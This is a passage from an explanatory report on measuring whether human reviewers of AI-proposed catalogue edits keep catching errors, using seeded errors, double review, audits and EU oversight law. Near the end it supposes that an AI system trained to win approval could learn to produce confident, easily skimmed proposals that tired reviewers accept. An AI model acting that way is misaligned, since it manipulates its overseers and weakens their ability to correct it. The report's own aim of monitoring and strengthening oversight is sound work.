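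Cho and Sun recommend using expert-checked answers to choose the release rule. Their method tests each possible rule with the same kind of calculation as for the 300 clean edits, and makes the tests stricter to account for trying several. Their case study used graded answers in place of expert checks. With 1,000 checks, the method released an average of 2.5% of answers without review. With 5,000, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong.

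That is a lot of checking to automate a quarter of the work, though it could be worthwhile if the same system then handles hundreds of thousands of questions. The number of checks needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 checks to reach their automation target reliably when the true error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%.

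Checking only the proposals with high risk scores would never reveal that the score was wrong about the others. Meta can find some of RADAR's mistakes through incidents, because a software fault often causes a noticeable problem. A wrong birth year rarely does, so the library has to keep sampling the proposals that its score rates as safe. Finding an error may take more than one sample. If 4 of every 900 low-risk proposals are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a one in four chance of containing no errors.

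## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

An organisation that rations its reviewers' time needs to know what share of errors they catch, which its logs don't record. It can estimate this by planting known errors in the queue, comparing two reviewers' independent decisions, or rechecking approved edits. These methods take work, so many organisations will be tempted to rely on numbers their software already collects.

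### Signs that are easy to log

An organisation can learn little from the approval rate when most proposals are right, and time per item is not much better. If an editor's average falls from 60 seconds to 20, the editor may have stopped opening the obituaries, or may have learned where in an obituary to look. A long time may only mean that the editor was interrupted.

An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. An editor who spends two seconds on each of 90 punctuation changes and five minutes on each of ten birth years averages about 32 seconds per item. That editor is probably doing a better job than one who spends 32 seconds on every item.

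Comment counts tend to fall when reviewers have less to object to. In the code-review data, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many.

Mitchell and colleagues propose some more telling signs. Review time may drop while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers may also spend no longer on complex work than on simple work, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The library could check whether its editors open the source more often for a birth year that many other libraries copy than for one that nobody uses. If they don't, they may not be thinking about the stakes.

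Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it. For example, editors who know the library counts opened links can open every link without reading anything.

These signs are still useful for deciding where to look. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. The careful reviewer from the first section, who approves 95.7% of proposals, has about a 1% chance of approving any given 100 in a row, compared with 61% for the hurried reviewer. But a careful reviewer who receives almost only correct proposals will also have long runs, so someone has to reread the proposals to find out whether the reviewer is missing errors.

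### How airports plant threats

Airport security has an extreme version of this problem, because real bombs are so rare that daily work gives almost no evidence of whether a screener would notice one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag.

Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, screeners learn from a message when they have found a projected item, missed one, or raised an alarm on a bag without one. After finding a projected item, the screener inspects the bag again with the item removed from the image. If the screener raised an alarm and there was no projected item, staff search the bag.

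The method is useful only if people who find projected threats also find real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint.

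Screeners with higher projection scores also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, after adjustment for test difficulty and item type. That is the difference between finding 79% of the items, the average in the covert tests, and finding about 85%.

This is good evidence that projection can distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, though it comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Screeners also found a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a 90% catch rate on seeded errors doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90% of real errors.

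Unrealistic images could explain some of that gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images, with and without the threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport that supplied the images would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%. The difference is only about one percentage point, so the covert tests were probably harder for other reasons as well.

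### Does planting threats improve detection?

Airports also use projection to keep screeners alert. It makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Both could plausibly help, but there is little evidence that they do.

Screeners' scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. But all the screeners saw projected images, so there was no comparison group. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, which could still leave many in use for years.

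The laboratory evidence on rare targets offers limited support. In the luggage experiment described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when half the images contained one than when only 1% did. At the airport, the system aimed to put threats in 2.9% of bags, much closer to 1% than to 50%.

Projection could even do some harm. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only meet projected threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was projected into it. Similarly, an editor who rejects a birth year and learns that it was not a seeded error might conclude that the proposal was fine. The library should tell the editor nothing about the rejection until someone has checked it.

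### Planting errors in an approval queue

The library could plant a false birth year in its queue in the same way. The planted errors have to resemble the errors the model makes. In the experiment with emissions figures, online workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and 31% of those that required applying a definition. Those workers would score 72% on a test in which four fifths of the planted errors looked like typing mistakes and the rest required applying a definition, but they would catch only 41% of the model's errors if those proportions were reversed.

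The library can make realistic seeds from past errors by changing the names and dates. These seeds will tend to be too easy, because the library knows only about the errors that somebody found. It should include some errors that a reviewer missed and that were found later, such as an obituary of the wrong writer.

A seeded birth year could end up in the catalogue, unlike a projected bomb, which exists only on a screen. The software must therefore block the change even if an editor approves it, and must hide the seed from anything else that reads the queue, such as another model looking for evidence. It should also tell the editor soon afterwards that the year was false, in case the editor remembers it as true. Testing with a false drug dose would be safer on a separate copy of the database.

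Seeds also make errors look more common than they are. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the library adds 50 seeds, the error rate editors see rises from 1% to 5.7%. This may make them more attentive, and the measured catch rate would then be higher than in an unseeded queue. The improvement could disappear when the seeding stops.

Planting errors in the queue may also make editors too suspicious. Suppose, as before, that a small mismatch appears in 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. A proposal with a mismatch has a 42% chance of being wrong in the seeded queue, but only an 11% chance among the real proposals. An editor who rejects every mismatch will therefore reject about 50 good changes for every 6 real errors caught. The library also needs to check a sample of rejections, because planting only errors measures how many errors editors catch but not how many good changes they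 reject.

### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose editors catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. Luck affects that figure, and a standard formula called the Wilson score interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.8), n is the number of seeds (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

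That range is too wide to detect a modest decline. If editors caught 33 of 50 the following quarter, the drop from 80% to 66% could easily be due to chance. The library would need about 290 seeds in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%.

Detecting rubber-stamping takes far fewer seeded errors than measuring the catch rate precisely. With only 20 seeds, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would almost never catch fewer than 8, and a hurried one who catches 10% would almost never catch 8 or more. Even a small library can therefore find out whether its review has collapsed.

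The interval covers only luck. If the seeds are easier than real errors, adding more of them will produce a more precise wrong answer.

### Comparing two reviewers

Seeds cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To learn about real errors, the library can have two editors review the same proposals without seeing each other's decisions, and then confirm which of the rejected proposals were wrong. Suppose the first editor finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found.

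| | Second editor found | Second editor missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor found | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| First editor missed | 6 | Unknown | |
| Total | 24 | | |

The second editor found 18 of the first editor's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the 24 errors this editor found are 60% of all the errors, the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the editors found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

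The estimate assumes that the second editor is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first editor found it. Usually, the errors that one editor finds are also easier for the other to find. For example, both might notice an impossible date but overlook an obituary of the wrong writer. Suppose there are 60 errors, and 20 of them involve mistaken identities that neither editor can recognise. The editors could still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 40. They would have missed 24 errors, not the 4 implied by the formula.

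The estimate is best treated as a minimum, though it can be too high if the editors specialise. If one checks dates and the other names, for example, they find fewer of the same errors.

The method takes many hours when errors are rare. If 1% of proposals are wrong, both editors must each read 4,000 proposals to encounter 40 errors. At two minutes per proposal, that takes 267 hours in total. If the library double-checks only the risky proposals, of which perhaps 6% are wrong, it needs about 44 hours, but it learns nothing about the rest.

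How often the two editors agree is easier to measure, but it can be badly misleading. If 3% of proposals are wrong and the reviewers decide independently, two careful reviewers like the one in the first section would agree on 95% of proposals, while two hurried reviewers would agree on 99% because they approve almost everything.

### Going back over approved edits

The library can also recheck approved edits some weeks later, when readers may have complained or new sources may have appeared. Suppose an editor approves 957 of 1,000 proposals, and an auditor finds 2 errors in a random 300 of them. That suggests the editor missed about 6 errors in all. If a check of the 43 rejections shows that 24 were justified, the catch rate is about

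24 / (24 + 6.4) = 79%

This estimate is based on real errors, which is a big advantage over seeding, but it depends heavily on the two errors in the audit. A 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 51% to 97%, wider than the interval from 50 seeds, even though the auditor read six times as many items. It makes sense to use both methods, because seeding gives a fairly precise catch rate but only for artificial errors.

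Auditors can be complacent too. If they know a colleague has approved every edit in front of them, they have little reason to expect mistakes. Mixing in rejected proposals and hiding the original decisions would help.

### Tracking individual reviewers

Team averages can hide one person who approves everything, but individual scores are noisy. If 20 editors all have a true catch rate of 80% and each gets 50 seeded errors, the lowest scorer will typically catch only about 70%. That person's next score will probably be higher even without retraining, so a manager who retrains them might wrongly credit the training.

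Buser and colleagues calculated how many seeds it takes to tell people apart. They used a measure called *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Multiplying the number of seeds by k changes the reliability from r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the earlier years of the study, about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By this formula, 200 images would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as mandatory training. An editor who reviews 100 items a day, 3 of them seeds, would need more than three months to see 200 seeds.

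Reliability fell as the screeners' scores rose. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, because so many people scored near the top that their results hardly differed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a minor interruption, so one miss may be reason enough. Retraining needs more evidence, since a careful reviewer misses one seed in five. Over 100 seeds, nearly half of such reviewers will miss three in a row at least once.

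They also propose monitoring the machine. An AI system trained to win approval could end up producing confident, easily skimmed proposals that tired people accept. An organisation could check whether the style of proposals changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. This idea is untested, but it is a reason to audit approvals before using them as training data.

### What European law requires

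A change to a rule that decides who receives a benefit might fall under the laws on automated decisions, though few changes to a library catalogue do. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that "solely" means without meaningful and active human participation. Clicking approve without considering the case does not count as such participation.

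Formal authority to disagree is not enough either. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes Polish job centres where, from 2014 to 2019, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories. But heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so.

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a self-assessment list for them, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It gives the error detection rate as an example of an indicator to track. It also includes independent double review of high-stakes decisions, regular sampling of decision logs, and planted anomalies where these would not harm anyone or impair the reviewers' work. It suggests no minimum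 detection rate and is not a test of legal compliance. Its example of a sampling rate is 10% of the logs, but the precision of the results depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, and 10% of 200 decisions is only 20.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and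 support.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it would publish joint guidelines with the Commission in 2026 on how the Act fits with data protection law.

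Neither the data protection guidance nor the AI Act sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could give its reviewers training, time and a stop button and still find that they miss most errors. A legal minimum would be hard to write, though, because an organisation that chose its own test errors could pass by planting obvious ones.

According to Buser and colleagues, EU aviation rules require additional training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a set threshold. Airports can use this threshold because the image libraries must also meet EU requirements, which makes it harder to pass with easy images. Reviewers of AI proposals have no comparable standard set of errors, so a catch rate of 80% at one organisation may reflect much better review than the same figure at another.
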